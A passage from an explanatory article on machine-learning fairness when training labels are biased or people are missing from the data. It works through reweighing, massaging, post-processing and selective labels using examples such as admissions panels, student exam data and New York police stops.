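Equalised odds does worse than equal opportunity, although it sounds stricter. Suppose the features reveal exactly who is qualified, and a model correctly accepts all 50 qualified women. The recorded labels count 20 of them as false positives, so the women's false positive rate is 20/70, or 29 per cent, while the men's is zero. Equalised odds requires the two rates to be equal, so it rules out these correct decisions.

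Blum and Stangl also rejected statistical parity as a constraint. It can fail when people are missing from the data, because the best model then accepts different shares of the remaining men and women. Wrong labels alone do not have that effect. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives the condition under which statistical parity succeeds. If nobody is missing, this condition reduces to the same inequality as for equal opportunity.

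### Which criteria withstand which errors

Blum and Stangl's recovery is exact partly because every applicant in their model has a chance of either e or 1 − e of deserving acceptance. Sharma and Deshpande show that biased labels move the constrained model's cut-offs away from 50 per cent, but no decision changes while the cut-offs stay between e and 1 − e, because no applicant's chance falls in that range. For other populations, they let the model abstain on uncertain cases, which an institution could pass to a person. If the best abstaining model satisfies equal opportunity, the same two inequalities guarantee the right decision for every applicant on whom it doesn't abstain.

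They also let the same bias act several times, as when records pass through a series of biased stages. Suppose e is 0.1 and each stage removes 40 per cent of the favourable labels that qualified women still have. The inequality then holds for four stages and fails at the fifth.

Liao and Naghizadeh study a firm whose applicants have scores on a continuous range. The firm accepts everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. It uses biased data to pick the most profitable cut-offs that satisfy a fairness criterion, and Liao and Naghizadeh then check whether those cut-offs satisfy the criterion on correct data.

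| Error in the data | Statistical parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unqualified members of the advantaged group recorded as qualified | Holds | Usually fails | Holds |
| Features of the disadvantaged group measured too low | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails |

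A fairness criterion remains reliable if the labelling error does not change the rates it uses. Random refusals of qualified women do not change the characteristics of the accepted women, so the true positive rate stays accurate. But they add qualified women to the refused group, which distorts the false positive rate. Equalised odds uses both rates, so either kind of labelling error can make it unreliable. The third row is a warning for anyone who knows that a dataset is biased but not whether the fault is in the labels or the features.

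A firm can satisfy the criterion without recovering the best decisions. In the first row of the table, bias raises the cut-offs for both groups. The firm treats the groups equally by its own measure, but it turns away qualified people from each and loses money.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Liao and Naghizadeh treated US credit scores as correct, then lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a constraint, the most profitable rule excluded Black borrowers altogether even at fairly low levels of bias, the collapse that Blum and Stangl predict. All of the constraints prevented this. But when the firm tried to equalise false positive rates, the gap in those rates rose to about 0.04, from under 0.01 with correct data. On census and German credit data with deliberately altered labels, constrained models were sometimes more accurate than unconstrained ones.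 However, the wrong constraint can do harm. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct labels, cites earlier work in which label errors left some fairness-aware algorithms more biased than ordinary ones.

### Prejudice as the smallest possible distortion

Jiang and Nachum assume a labeller who tries to be accurate but is prejudiced. In their model the deserved labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as statistical parity. The recorded labels violate it by a certain amount, and are otherwise as close to the deserved labels as they can be. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The assumption leads to a formula for the probability of label y for a person with features x:

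recorded(y | x) ∝ deserved(y | x) × exp(−Σ λₖcₖ(x, y))

The function cₖ expresses the k-th fairness condition, and λₖ measures how strongly the labeller violated it. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the deserved labels in terms of the recorded ones. For statistical parity, cₖ depends only on the person's group and label, so under the formula, prejudice multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same number for everyone in a group. Weights on the training records also multiply odds, so suitable weights can undo this kind of prejudice without changing any labels.

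The λs are unknown, and the algorithm finds them by trial. For the panel, with women as the protected group, it would go as follows:

1. Train a model with equal weights. It accepts 30 per cent of women, against 40 per cent of all applicants.
2. Add the shortfall of 0.10 to λ, which started at zero.
3. Compute exp(0.10) = 1.105. Accepted women now get a weight of 1.105/2.105 = 0.525, refused women get 0.475, and every man gets 0.5.
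4. Retrain, measure the new shortfall and repeat. Jiang and Nachum ran 100 rounds.

If sex were the only feature, the weights would settle at 0.7 for accepted women and 0.3 for refused women, a ratio of 2.33, as in Blum and Stangl's re-weighting.

Jiang and Nachum prove that a flexible enough model trained with the right λs approaches the deserved labels as the data grow. The bound on the average squared error shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of records and D the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. A second version of the theorem depends on the number of dimensions the data actually vary in, which can be far smaller than D.

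In tests on five standard datasets with four fairness conditions, the method left the smallest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. On census income data, it cut the violation of statistical parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2 to 16.5 per cent. On data about crime in US communities, the error rate rose from 11.6 to 30.1 per cent. Both error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, so we cannot use them to judge whether the method recovered the labels people deserved.

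In a further experiment, Jiang and Nachum took images of handwritten digits and relabelled a random fifth of the training images as 2. They then tested each method against the true labels.

| Training | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Biased labels, post-processing | 89.79% |
| Biased labels, Lagrange multipliers | 94.05% |
| Biased labels, iterative weights | 97.00% |

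The weights recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy without changing any labels. But the algorithm needed one fact that the biased labels did not contain, the true share of 2s. Jiang and Nachum supplied it by setting the algorithm's target at 10 per cent. Correcting the panel's decisions in the same way would require knowing how many women deserved a place.

### Two panels, one file

The panel's table shows 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women accepted. So far we have assumed that 50 women were qualified and the panel wrongly refused 20 of them. The table would be the same if only 30 women were qualified and the panel judged everyone correctly. A method that uses only the table must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

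More features do not necessarily help. Suppose that in the first story, judging by everything in their applications, half the women have a 90 per cent chance of deserving acceptance and half have a 10 per cent chance. The panel refuses 40 per cent of the deserving at random, so the recorded chances of acceptance are 54 and 6 per cent. If the women's chances of deserving acceptance in the second story are 54 and 6 per cent, the two files have the same pattern in every column, even with a million applicants. Any number of qualified women from 30 to 100 could have produced the table, with f anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

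Jiang and Nachum agree that recovery is impossible without further assumptions, and they assume that the deserved labels satisfy the chosen fairness condition. Blum and Stangl assume that equal shares of both groups are qualified, which rules out the second story and lets them calculate f from the table as 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.4. They concede that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The résumé audit in the previous section also supports the assumption, since the researchers themselves made the age groups equal.

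Sometimes an institution can avoid using the women's labels. Blum and Stangl note that if the same model is best for both groups, a developer can train it on the men alone. In a similar test on real datasets, Ceccon and colleagues found that leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data was better for fairness than including it when as few as a fifth of that group's favourable labels had been switched. Training only on the men replaces the assumption of equal shares with the assumption that the same features indicate merit in both groups. The men's records may also contain little information about features that few men have.

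### If the panel refused women at random

Suppose outside evidence has shown that the first story is true. If the refusals were random, each woman's recorded chance of acceptance is 0.6 times her true chance of deserving it, so dividing by 0.6 recovers the true chance.

The same calculation is common in *positive-unlabelled learning*, which deals with data where a positive label is reliable but a missing one is ambiguous. For instance, a patient with no diabetes diagnosis in their medical records may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Bekker and Davis (2018) survey the field in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* and call the 0.6 the *label frequency*. They explain that a developer who knows either the label frequency or the share of people who are truly positive can calculate the other, but a developer who knows neither must make further assumptions. *Fairness-aware Model-agnostic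 Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2022) adds fairness conditions to this approach, but it assumes the same label frequency for everybody, so it doesn't cover a panel that overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men.

Reweighing makes a different calculation. It multiplies the women's odds by 1.56 and the men's by 0.67, while the panel's refusals multiplied the women's chances, not their odds, and left the men's alone. The results for four applicants are:

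| Applicant | True chance | Recorded chance | After reweighing | Women's chance divided by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong woman | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Strong man | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Weak woman | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weak man | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

At a cut-off of 50 per cent, reweighing leads to the right decisions for all four groups, strong and weak men and women, as Blum and Stangl's model predicts. But many institutions have a fixed number of places and take the applicants with the highest scores. If half of each sex is strong and there are 60 places, ranking by the reweighed model's scores gives 50 places to strong men and 10 to equally strong women. Among weak applicants, women rank above equally weak men.

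Reweighing equalises the weighted outcome rates for women and men in the training data, but not the model's scores. These average 37 per cent for women and 46 per cent for men, so about half of the original 20-point gap remains. Ionescu and colleagues found a similar reduction in simulations, where reweighing cut a gap in positive predictions from 4.1 points to 2.1. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that a condition on the training weights does not formally guarantee anything about the model's predictions.

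*ProbLog4Fairness*, a recent method, builds the division by 0.6 into training. The developer writes the assumed bias as a short program of probabilities. A neural network predicts the deserved label, the program converts that into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares only this second prediction with the data. In the panel example, if the network gave a woman a 0.9 chance of deserving acceptance, the program would predict a 0.54 chance (0.9 × 0.6) that the panel accepted her. Training would therefore not penalize the network for rating her above the share of such women whom the panel accepted.

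On artificial data with a known bias rate, this method came close to a model trained on the correct labels. It also worked when the two groups really differed, removing only the part of the gap due to prejudice, whereas the rival methods forced the gap to zero. With a true bias rate of 0.3, small mistakes in the assumed rate did little harm. But when the network also has to learn the bias rate, the problem of the two panels returns, because there is no longer a single best answer and some of the equally good ones are biased models.

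### If the panel penalised career gaps

Assuming that refusals are random is convenient, but often implausible when they come from human prejudice. Suppose half of the 50 qualified women have a career gap, and the panel refused 20 of those 25 and none of the others. It still accepted 30 women, so the table and the average label frequency of 0.6 are unchanged. But the label frequency is now 0.2 for women with a career gap and 1 for women without one.

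Dividing everybody's chance by 0.6 now makes things worse. A strong woman without a gap has a recorded chance of 0.90, which becomes an impossible 1.5. A strong woman with a gap has a recorded chance of 0.18, which becomes 0.30 with this repair and 0.25 with reweighing. The repaired model still rejects her at 0.30.

Equal opportunity fails too. Suppose the features reveal exactly who is qualified. A model that accepts all 100 qualified applicants makes 20 recorded errors, one for each woman the panel wrongly refused. A second model refuses all 25 qualified women with career gaps. It makes only 5 recorded errors among the women, which gives them a recorded true positive rate of 25/30, or 83 per cent. To match that rate among the men, it also refuses about 8 qualified men, for a total of roughly 13 errors. Constrained training therefore selects the second model over the first. This model satisfies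 equal opportunity on the recorded labels, yet it accepts 83 per cent of the qualified men and only half of the qualified women.

The constraint worked under random refusal because the accepted women were a fair sample of the qualified ones. Here only 5 of the 30 accepted women have a career gap, compared with half of the women who deserved a place. Researchers call label errors that depend on a person's features, as these do, *instance-dependent*. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that they are common in practice, because ambiguous and difficult cases are more likely to be mislabeled.

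Repair is still possible if someone knows the label frequency for each kind of applicant. Bekker and Davis note that a developer who understands how positives go missing can build this into training, but otherwise needs further assumptions. One such assumption, similar to the one behind preferential sampling, is that borderline positives go missing most often. This assumption preserves the ranking of applicants, but does not fit a panel that marked down strong candidates for a career gap. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, developed a practical method for cases where the mechanism is unknown, and report that allowing for possible selection bias improved their models.

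Another approach is to look for the wrong labels directly. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) estimated how strongly each training record affects a model's predictions. They switched 20 per cent of the labels in one class of a chest X-ray dataset, and the switched records had consistently higher influence. Most labels in that class were still right, so the wrong ones stood out. But the panel misjudged 20 of the 25 qualified women with career gaps, so the five correct records are the most likely to look like mistakes.

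The most direct evidence comes from a small set of cases that have both a recorded label and a trustworthy one. *ProbLog4Fairness* used such data for celebrity photographs, in which the labels for a slightly open mouth were often wrong and the errors were related to smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones. Correcting for all three together worked much better than correcting for any one, and recovered part of the improvement a model gained from clean labels.

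The school could have a second, unprejudiced panel re-read the 70 refused applications from women. That panel would find 20 wrongful refusals, and dividing by 0.6 would seem to be the right repair. The school would see that all 20 came from one kind of applicant only if it sorted the applications by career gap, and it would have no reason to do that unless it already suspected that career gaps mattered.

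## Student grades: eight correction methods judged against fair labels

A school could get two labels for each refused applicant, one from the original decision and one from a fairer process, by having a second panel re-read the applications. Exams make it easy to get both labels, because researchers can ask strangers to guess who passed and compare the guesses with the real results. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) did this for 856 secondary-school pupils. Developers can train a corrected model on the guesses, as they would on any biased record, and then count its errors against the real results.

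### Strangers guess who passed

The file contains 428 girls and 428 boys, with exam grades from 0 to 20 and a pass mark of 10. 84 per cent of the girls and 81 per cent of the boys passed. Lenders and Calders, in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, treat the exam result as the deserved label because every pupil had a chance to show what they could do, which a rejected job applicant does not get. Lenders (2024) concedes in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, a doctoral thesis that describes the experiment in full, that the result may still reflect unequal preparation, since some families can pay for private lessons.

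The guessers were 107 volunteers from social media and from websites where people trade survey responses. About 69 per cent were women, and 94 per cent were under 35. Each saw profiles of eight pupils, ranked the pupils and predicted their grades. The profiles gave details such as study time, absences and alcohol consumption, along with a first name that revealed the pupil's sex. About 70 per cent of the guessers first saw material meant to trigger a stereotype. Some of these saw three example pupils, two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one, and others saw a graph in which risk factors such as absences hurt boys more than girls.

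A pilot with 157 people had tested whether such a bias existed by showing everyone the same profiles, with a boy's name for some people and a girl's name for others. People predicted lower grades for the boy on some profiles, but not on those of pupils with stereotypically good habits, such as long study hours.

To test correction methods, Lenders turned the rankings into labels. In each set of eight pupils, the two ranked lowest got a fail and the two ranked highest got a pass. The middle four kept their real results, so at least half of the biased labels are correct by design.

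| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 361 | 346 |
| Recorded as passing | 324 | 248 |
| Passed, but recorded as failing | 54 | 105 |
| Failed, but recorded as passing | 17 | 7 |

The gap grew from 3.5 percentage points in the real results to nearly 18 in the biased labels. In the notation of Ceccon and colleagues, f is 0.30 (105/346) for boys and 0.15 for girls, so the guessers underrated both sexes, but boys twice as often.

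The mistakes depended on pupils' habits as well as their sex. Of the 159 pupils who passed but have a fail in the biased labels, 94 reported less than two hours of study. Among all pupils who reported studying that little, 36 per cent of boys and 32 per cent of girls had a wrong fail, compared with 16 per cent of boys and 8 per cent of girls among the rest. Boys were also twice as likely to be in the low-study group, so a prejudice against pupils who study little hurt them more, even though boys and girls in that group were wrongly failed at similar rates. This pattern is closer to the panel that penalised career gaps than to the one that refused women at random.

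### Two methods lose their apparent advantage

Lenders trained models on the biased labels with four different corrections, then tested them on both sets of labels. One of the four was *massaging*, another pre-processing method from Kamiran and Calders. It changes labels in pairs:

1. Train a separate model to score everyone's chance of the favourable outcome.
2. Find the highest-scoring refused member of the disadvantaged group and change the label to an acceptance.
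3. Find the lowest-scoring accepted member of the advantaged group and change the label to a refusal.
4. Repeat until both groups have the same acceptance rate.

For the panel that accepted 50 men and 30 women, massaging would promote 10 women and demote 10 men. The label repair in the hiring experiment also changed labels in pairs, but it chose people by the estimated effect of age, while massaging chooses borderline cases.

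The second pre-processing method, *situation testing*, compares each boy with the most similar boys and the most similar girls. If the girls passed much more often than the boys, it treats his fail as discrimination. The other two methods were in-processing, and both aimed at statistical parity. *Exponentiated gradient reduction* repeatedly retrains an ordinary model, with new weights on the errors each time, until the model meets a fairness condition. *Meta-fair learning* builds its own model under such a condition.

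Massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction looked successful when judged by the guesses, since they narrowed the gap between boys and girls with little loss of accuracy. They also narrowed the gap when judged by the exam results, but their predictions were less accurate than those of a model with no correction. Lenders calls this a form of window dressing, because more boys passed but not necessarily the boys who deserved to. Situation testing did better, especially with logistic regression. Meta-fair learning had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap.

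The table of labels suggests that massaging failed because it demotes one girl for every boy it promotes, and nearly all the girls' recorded passes were correct. Equalising the pass rates takes 38 of these swaps. Of the 180 boys with a recorded fail, 105 had really passed, so promoting 38 at random would correct about 22 labels and make 16 wrong. Of the 324 girls with a recorded pass, 307 had really passed, so demoting 38 at random would correct about 2 labels and make 36 wrong. The total number of wrong labels would rise from 183 to about 211. Massaging picks borderline cases, which should improve on chance, but its scoring model learns from the same biased labels. It also keeps the overall pass rate at the guessers' 67 per cent, when 83 per cent of pupils really passed.

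The 83 per cent pass rate is also a problem for the test, because a rule that passed everyone would be 83 per cent accurate on the exam results and would treat boys and girls identically. On this dataset, a correction can improve on both measures just by passing more pupils, regardless of which ones.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested ten methods on the same pupils, five of them in-processing. Three of those five add a penalty for unfairness during training. Another trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the first network's internal workings, and penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. The fifth was exponentiated gradient reduction again. Each method ran at several strengths. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guessers' labels, as most of the literature would predict. But fairness and accuracy rose together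 when measured against the exam results, and the methods with the best balance on the biased labels did worse.

Both studies found that biased labels give a misleading ranking of the methods. They differ on whether narrowing the gap raises accuracy, since Lenders found two methods that narrowed it but lowered accuracy. Defrance and colleagues used a small neural network and treated parents' education as a sensitive attribute alongside sex, which may explain part of the difference. The dataset is also small, with about 86 pupils in each of Lenders's ten test sets, too few to rank similar methods with confidence.

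### Injecting a known bias

The guessers produced only one kind of bias. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) compared several in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They started with student data in which men and women had similar results, and treated the original labels as fair. They then added bias to the training data in a controlled way, trained models on it with and without corrections, and tested the models on the original data.

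| Dataset | Students | Share male | Gap in pass rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School pupils | 649 | 41% | 5.7 |
| School pupils, balanced | 532 | 50% | 0 |
| Open University, science course | 7,040 | 82% | 2.5 |
| Open University, social science course | 7,632 | 12% | 2.6 |

Male students are the disadvantaged group in every dataset. To inject label bias, Legast and colleagues lowered their scores before applying the pass mark:

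recorded score = true score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise

Female students' grades get the noise but not the deduction. If grades run from 0 to 20, a β of 0.3 takes three marks off every boy's grade. If we ignore the noise, boys who earned 10, 11 or 12 now fail. The program at St George's made similar deductions for non-European names.

Selection bias took three forms. *Random selection* removed male students by chance. *Self-selection* mostly removed men with low scores, just as less qualified women may be less likely than similar men to apply for jobs in a male-dominated field. *Malicious selection* removed men who passed and women who failed, as someone might do to make men look worse. In all three, the remaining labels were correct.

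### The methods on trial

Legast and colleagues compared eight corrections. Three act before training: reweighing, massaging and dropping the sensitive attribute (*fairness through unawareness*). The other five adjust a trained model's output. The researchers left out in-processing, which constrains the model during training, because such a model can reach its fairness target by selecting weaker members of a disadvantaged group over stronger ones.

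*Equalised-odds post-processing* changes some decisions at random. For each group it chooses two probabilities, a for letting an acceptance stand and b for turning a refusal into an acceptance. Both the true positive rate and the false positive rate then change according to

new rate = a × old rate + b × (1 − old rate)

The method finds the values of a and b that make both rates equal across groups with the fewest errors. Suppose a model has these rates:

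| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Adjustment | New rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 30% | Reverse one acceptance in six | 75% and 25% |
| Women | 70% | 10% | Accept one refusal in six | 75% and 25% |

The groups now have equal rates, but accuracy drops from 80 to 75 per cent if half of each group has a favourable label. One man in six loses his place, although nothing he has done distinguishes him from the other five.

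The calibrated version tries to keep a model's scores *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 70 per cent of people who score 0.7 have the favourable label. It replaces the scores of some randomly chosen people with their group's average until a looser form of equalised odds holds.

*Reject-option classification* changes only the model's least certain decisions. For example, it might accept everyone from the disadvantaged group who scores between 0.45 and 0.55 and reject everyone else in that range. A wider band changes more decisions, and the developer sets the width to meet a fairness target. Legast and colleagues tried three targets: statistical parity, equal opportunity and *average odds*, which is the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Because the gaps keep their signs, a gap of +10 points and one of −10 average to zero.

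### Different biases need different corrections

The table summarises the results for random forests, the most accurate and stable of the three kinds of model Legast and colleagues trained. "Nearly fair" means close to a model trained on the original data, and "no help" includes some cases of harm. All columns leave out the most extreme levels of bias.

| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
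|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helps | Nearly fair | Nearly fair |
| Massaging | Helps | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Dropping sex | Helps | Nearly fair | Nearly fair |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | No help | No help | No help |
| Calibrated version | No help | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, statistical parity | Nearly fair | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
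| Reject option, equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, average odds | Mixed | Mixed | No help |

Reweighing suits selection bias because missing people change how often each combination of group and label appears, and the weights correct this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each deserve acceptance, and every label is right. Somebody then deletes 20 of the accepted men and 20 of the refused women, which leaves 30 acceptances and 50 refusals for men, and 50 acceptances and 30 refusals for women. Reweighing gives each of the four subgroups a weighted total of 40, which restores the true acceptance rate of one half for both sexes. When a biased panel had mislabelled the women, the same method closed only half the gap to the right rate.

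In this example, massaging would promote 10 men and demote 10 women to equalise the acceptance rates. All 20 changes would be wrong because the original labels were correct, and the model would then train on label bias that the correction had created. In the experiment, massaging favoured men on the large science course more as the malicious selection grew stronger. Reject-option classification with a parity target also overcorrected, and more severely, because it changed the final decisions directly.

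Self-selection can also make these corrections fail. When weaker men are missing from the training data, the remaining men look better than men in general. Massaging and reject-option classification can only raise outcomes for the group that the developer has named as disadvantaged and lower them for the other. Here the disadvantaged group is men, so both methods add to the error. A developer using such a method has to know which group the data favors, as well as which group has suffered discrimination elsewhere.

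When labels are biased, relabelling at least acts on the labels themselves. Reject-option classification with a parity target was the best method at moderate and high levels of bias, though at low levels it reduced accuracy on the balanced school data. Massaging narrowed the gaps in almost every case, but its effect on accuracy was moderate at best. Reweighing also mostly helped, but could reduce accuracy when the bias was strong.

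The science course, where men are 82 per cent of students, was especially hard for methods that pull both groups towards the overall pass rate. Suppose half of 820 men and half of 180 women deserve to pass, but biased labels give passes to only 205 of the men and to all 90 deserving women. The overall pass rate is then 29.5 per cent. Massaging would bring both groups to that rate with about 37 label swaps, leaving men far below the 50 per cent they deserve and taking away two-fifths of the women's passes. A model trained without data on sex has a similar problem, because most of its training records are from men with lowered scores, and it applies the same harsh standard to women. Reject-option classification can change the overall rate. In a mostly male class, passing the borderline men and failing the borderline women raises the total number of passes, which is probably why this method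 did better.

The injected label bias also favours massaging and reject-option classification, which change borderline cases. A fixed deduction turns a pass into a fail mainly for students just above the pass mark, whereas the human guessers' mistakes clustered among pupils who studied little. Massaging helped against the fixed deduction but reduced accuracy on the guessers' labels. Neither Lenders nor Defrance and colleagues tried reject-option classification on the guessers' labels, so the evidence that it works against label bias comes only from the fixed deduction.

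Dropping sex as an input worked well partly because sex had almost nothing to do with the original results in these datasets, so a model lost little by ignoring it. Legast and colleagues expect the method to do worse where other features are stronger proxies for the sensitive attribute. This was the case in Kamiran and Calders's census test, where deleting sex left the gap almost unchanged.

### Why equalised odds keeps the bias

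England cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades. It adjusted them to match each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade than she deserved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that the algorithm did what its designers intended. It was reliable by the usual standard, which is agreement with the past. The authorities later raised grades to match teachers' predictions, but this did not address the inequalities that had held some schools back.

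Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure *bias-preserving* if a model that reproduces its labels without error always satisfies it, however unfair the labels are, and *bias-transforming* if such a model can fail it. A model that exactly copies the panel that accepted 50 men and 30 women satisfies equalised odds, which is bias-preserving, but fails statistical parity, which is bias-transforming, because it keeps the panel's 20-point gap.

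Equalised-odds post-processing would therefore leave such a copy unchanged, with a at 1 and b at 0 for both sexes, and the 20 wrongly refused women would still be refused. Real models are imperfect copies, so the method changes some of their decisions, but it moves them towards equal agreement with the panel. In the student experiments it sometimes narrowed the gaps, usually by sacrificing accuracy. When label bias was low, it mostly made equalised odds worse on the fair labels.

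Legast and colleagues compared each model's scores on the biased and original test data. Statistical parity was identical, because it depends only on the model's decisions, while accuracy and equalised odds changed. On the science course, reject-option classification with a parity or equal opportunity target performed best on the original labels but looked poor on the biased ones. Massaging, equalised-odds post-processing and removing sex from the inputs looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* reports a similar reversal, in which biased labels could make a corrected model appear less equitable.

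Statistical parity is no longer reliable when people are missing from the data. In the file with 20 men and 20 women deleted, a model that judged everybody correctly would accept 30 of 80 men and 50 of 80 women. An auditor would see a 25-point gap even though the model is fair. In the student experiments with selection bias, the best models still appeared unfair on the biased test data, and a gap near zero suggested a problem with the model.

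Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people. They read European non-discrimination law as aiming to level the playing field as well as prevent new discrimination, and they argue that an organisation using a bias-preserving measure may have to justify it. Statistical parity is still not the right target everywhere, as the breast cancer screening example showed. Equalised odds is also a much better measure when the labels are fair. On the original student labels, it improved whenever statistical parity did.

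### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many papers on fairness methods plot accuracy against a fairness measure and look for the best compromise. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* explains the reasoning. The most accurate model usually makes more errors for one group than another. If nobody can improve its accuracy for the worse-off group, the only way to equalise the errors is to make more of them for the better-off group, which lowers overall accuracy.

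Biased labels create an additional trade-off that has nothing to do with this argument. Consider a model that accepts all 50 deserving men and all 50 deserving women, and a second model that copies the panel:

| | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on deserved labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fair model | 90% | 100% |
| Copy of the panel | 100% | 90% |

A developer who had only the recorded labels would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 10 points, when it really raises accuracy by 10. Trying to limit the supposed loss would keep the model close to the panel's prejudice.

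Legast and colleagues credit Wick, Panda and Tristan with showing in 2019, on simulated data, that fairness and accuracy can rise together when the test labels are unbiased. Legast's team extended this result to real student records, where several corrections improved both. Some corrections also made decisions more consistent between similar people, which researchers often expect to conflict with equality between groups.

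These findings depend on what counts as fair. Legast and colleagues chose datasets with nearly equal pass rates because they assumed the groups would be equal in a fair world. A perfectly accurate model on such data comes close to statistical parity, so any correction that recovers the original labels must improve both accuracy and parity. If the groups really differed, forcing parity on them would reduce accuracy even on perfect labels. In Lenders's test, massaging reduced accuracy on both the biased and the fair labels, so a loss of accuracy on biased labels does not prove that a correction worked.

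### Which faults do the most damage

Without any correction, label bias was by far the most harmful fault in the student data. Randomly removing male students made almost no difference beyond shrinking the dataset. Self-selection and malicious selection also had little effect on the large Open University courses, except at extreme levels, as long as the models were given good information about each student. When Legast and colleagues cut the features from 17 to the 9 least informative about a student's work, the models relied more on sex, and both kinds of selection made them noticeably less fair.

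Ceccon and colleagues had also found label bias worse than underrepresentation, in very different data where the groups had unequal rates of favourable labels from the start. In the US census file, 31 per cent of men had the favourable label against 11 per cent of women, and in the crime data the figures were 73 and 18 per cent for the two ethnic groups. The ranking is more credible because the two studies agree despite this difference. But Ceccon and colleagues simulated underrepresentation only by removing people at random, so their finding that it does less harm than label bias does not extend to cases where the chance of being in the file depends on the outcome.

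Of the two groups of researchers, only Ceccon and colleagues tested wrong labels and missing people together, and they removed people at random. Results for each fault alone may not carry over to the combination, because the two faults can hide each other. In Blum and Stangl's example, they did so and left equal acceptance rates.

Legast and colleagues also tried Ceccon and colleagues' remedy of leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data, so that its most reliable records can be used for testing. With malicious selection in the student data, this brought the gaps between men and women close to zero. Accuracy fell only slightly on the Open University courses with all 17 features, but it fell a great deal on the two school datasets, where too few girls' records remained to train a good model.

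## New York police stops: when people decide who enters the data

In the student experiments, the researchers started with everybody's exam results and deleted some, but nobody can fill in the gaps in police records. Officers in New York may stop a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may frisk the person (pat down their outer clothing) if they suspect a weapon. They file a report on each stop but keep no record of the people they let pass. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) reports that they made around 600,000 stops in 2011, about 90 per cent of which led to no evidence of a crime. According to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), a federal court ruled in 2013 that the police had carried out such stops with racial animus.

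### Selective labels

Suppose 1,000 people walk past a group of officers and 50 of them carry a weapon. The officers search 100 people and find 20 weapons.

| | People | Carrying a weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Not searched | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The file contains only the first row. Every label in it is correct, but a model trained on it will estimate the average risk at 20 per cent, four times the true figure. If the model flags exactly the 20 armed people in the file, it will seem to catch everyone who was armed, although 30 others went unnoticed. This is the selective labels problem, which the first section illustrated with bank loans. Judges create it too, because a defendant can fail to appear in court only if a judge releases them before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025)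 points out that standard tests then measure a model's errors only among people whom earlier decisions placed in the data.

Who enters the police data depends on the suspicions of 911 callers as well as the decisions of officers. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) analysed 34,009 New York stops from 2018 to 2020 and traced 62 per cent of them to 911 calls.

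Some fairness measures become useless on such data. Equal opportunity compares the share of applicants who would repay that a bank accepts from each group. A bank that checks only its own borrowers will always find a gap of zero, because it accepted all of them. In a lending simulation, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* tested three fairness methods that measured the gap only among accepted applicants. They left true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, while a method that ignored fairness left 0.38.

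### Residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou study what happens when a developer corrects a model for fairness using selected data. They treat innocence as the favourable label, so equal opportunity requires the model to target the same share of innocent people in each group.

Suppose a city has 1,000 innocent white people and 1,000 innocent Black people. In each group, 100 are near a crime scene, and a model targets only those people, so it wrongly targets 10 per cent of each group. But the officers who collected the data stopped every Black person, while they stopped only the 100 white people near a crime scene and 100 of the other 900.

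| Innocent people | In the file | Of these, near a crime scene | Wrongly targeted, in the file | Wrongly targeted, in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| Black | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |

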